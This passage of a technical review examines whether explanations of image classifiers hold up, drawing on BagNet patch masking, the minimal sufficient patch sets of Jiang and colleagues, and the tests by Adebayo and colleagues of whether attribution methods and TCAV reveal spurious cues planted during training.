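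ResNet-50 still depends on many of the same image regions as a BagNet. Masking the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest, which cover about 13% of the image, lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Masking the squares chosen by the best of four attribution methods lowered it only to 0.38, although these methods had full access to ResNet-50 and the BagNet had none. This is good evidence about which regions matter, but it doesn't show that ResNet-50 adds up the evidence from them independently.

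Burgert and colleagues' shuffling experiment cannot settle that question either. Each piece in their 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits inside one piece at only about 5 of every 37 positions in each direction, or less than 2% of positions overall. The shuffle would cut up nearly all the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet uses, so its accuracy should fall too.

If a network classifies images by adding up evidence from small fragments, the explanation "this is a dog because it has legs" is false, even though every important patch may lie on a leg. A suitable test would move a whole leg elsewhere in the picture, then cut it into small pieces and scatter them. A network with a leg detector should lose the evidence from the leg when the leg is in pieces. Moving the leg intact instead tests whether the network's output depends on how the leg is attached to the dog.

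### Several sets of patches, each sufficient

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, asked how little of a picture a network needs. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into a 7-by-7 grid and searched for small sets of patches that could stand in for the whole. A set N is sufficient for picture I if

p(N) ≥ 0.9 × p(I)

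where p is the probability of the class that the network predicted for the full picture, and a blurred version of the picture replaces everything outside N. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it also passes.

A picture can have several such sets of patches. Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets is enough, but each is no longer enough when it loses a few patches. They call it compositional if its confidence comes from many patches, so that losing some lowers the probability only gradually. To tell these apart, they removed patches from the sufficient sets and counted how many reduced sets kept at least half of the original probability.

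| Network | Sufficient sets found per picture | Patches per set | Reduced sets that kept half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

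Jiang and colleagues conclude that traditional convolutional networks are more disjunctive than transformers. The last column strongly supports this, but the number of sufficient sets supports it only for the newer ResNet-50, since VGG19 and the older ResNet-50 had fewer sets than any of the transformers. The search also kept only a few candidates at a time, so it may have missed some sets. The researchers add that these are trends over thousands of pictures, and that any of the networks may use either strategy on a given picture.

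ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network, but it behaves more like a transformer here. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. Older convolutional networks usually rescale each filter separately (batch normalisation), while ConvNeXt rescales across filters (layer normalisation). In a version of ConvNeXt with smaller filters, switching to batch normalisation reduced the count in the last column from 3,090 to 673. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active filters dominate the decision.

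A list of parts is a poor explanation when more than one combination of parts would be enough for the network's answer. Suppose a network answers "dog" if it detects either the eyes and nose or the legs and tail. For a photograph that shows all four, a system might explain the answer by "eyes, nose, legs and tail". Hiding the tail alone doesn't change the answer, because the eyes and nose are still visible. If the nose and tail are both hidden, the network no longer answers "dog", even though the eyes and legs are still visible. The accurate explanation is that either pair would have been enough.

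A list of parts can also be wrong when each decision depends on only one part. Suppose a network recognises 60 of 100 dog photographs only by the face, 30 only by the legs and 10 only by the tail. "The network recognises dogs by their faces, legs and tails" is then a fair description of the whole collection but a false explanation of any single decision. A system that learned what to write from the whole collection could make this mistake every time, even though the network uses each part in some photographs.

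An investigator could test such a sentence by searching for minimal sufficient sets of parts instead of squares. One square in Jiang and colleagues' grid may contain half a paw and some grass, so we can't tell from their results how many of the sets correspond to parts. Rendering the object with and without each part, as Hesse and colleagues did with cartoon birds, would avoid this problem and any side effects of the blurring.

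### Planted cues and a blurred background

BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photograph. But they largely ignored the forest behind a deer. Nobody can tell in advance which backgrounds a network will use, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted their own cues and checked whether explanations revealed them.

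They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class, they added a hospital tag, added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They then took pictures that the trained network had assigned to other classes, added the cue and measured

spurious score = pictures that switch to the cue's class / all pictures tested

A network counted as dependent on the cue if it scored above 0.85. The comparison networks scored below 0.1 for all three cues. In a breed classifier that depends on blur, blurring the background would therefore change its answer for more than 85 of 100 dogs of other breeds, although their faces, legs and tails stayed the same.

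When the researchers knew to include the tag in the picture, attribution maps highlighted it, but they often did so even for networks that didn't depend on it. For the dog breeds, the researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that depended on the tag and 0.76 for the network that didn't. Maps from the other three methods scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher for the dependent network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the dependence, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

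TCAV, which tests concepts that the user chooses, did better with visible cues. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and seldom gave false positives, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between networks that depended on a cue and those that didn't. A method limited to parts could therefore produce a normal-looking explanation for a network that relies on a hospital tag.

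Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that depended on a planted cue, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Among people who also saw explanations but weren't warned about possible cues, the median was 3 for each of the three types of explanation tested, so they were more cautious but didn't reject the network. Among people who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

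*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the user doesn't know about, and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues' results don't entirely rule this out, because maps from dependent and normal networks differed somewhat even on pictures without the tag. But someone checking a single classifier usually has no normal version of it to compare with.

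If a network depends on blur, "this is a Pomeranian because of its face and fur" is false for a picture in which the blurred background decided the answer. Blurring the backgrounds in pictures of other breeds would reveal the dependence, but only an investigator who already suspected blur would try it. Swapping whole backgrounds between breeds requires less guesswork and could also expose reliance on lawns or fingers, though it would miss reliance on a tag on the dog itself. Even if a network has a high spurious score, part-based explanations could still be true for some pictures, because when the background is sharp the network has to use something else, which may well be the dog's face.
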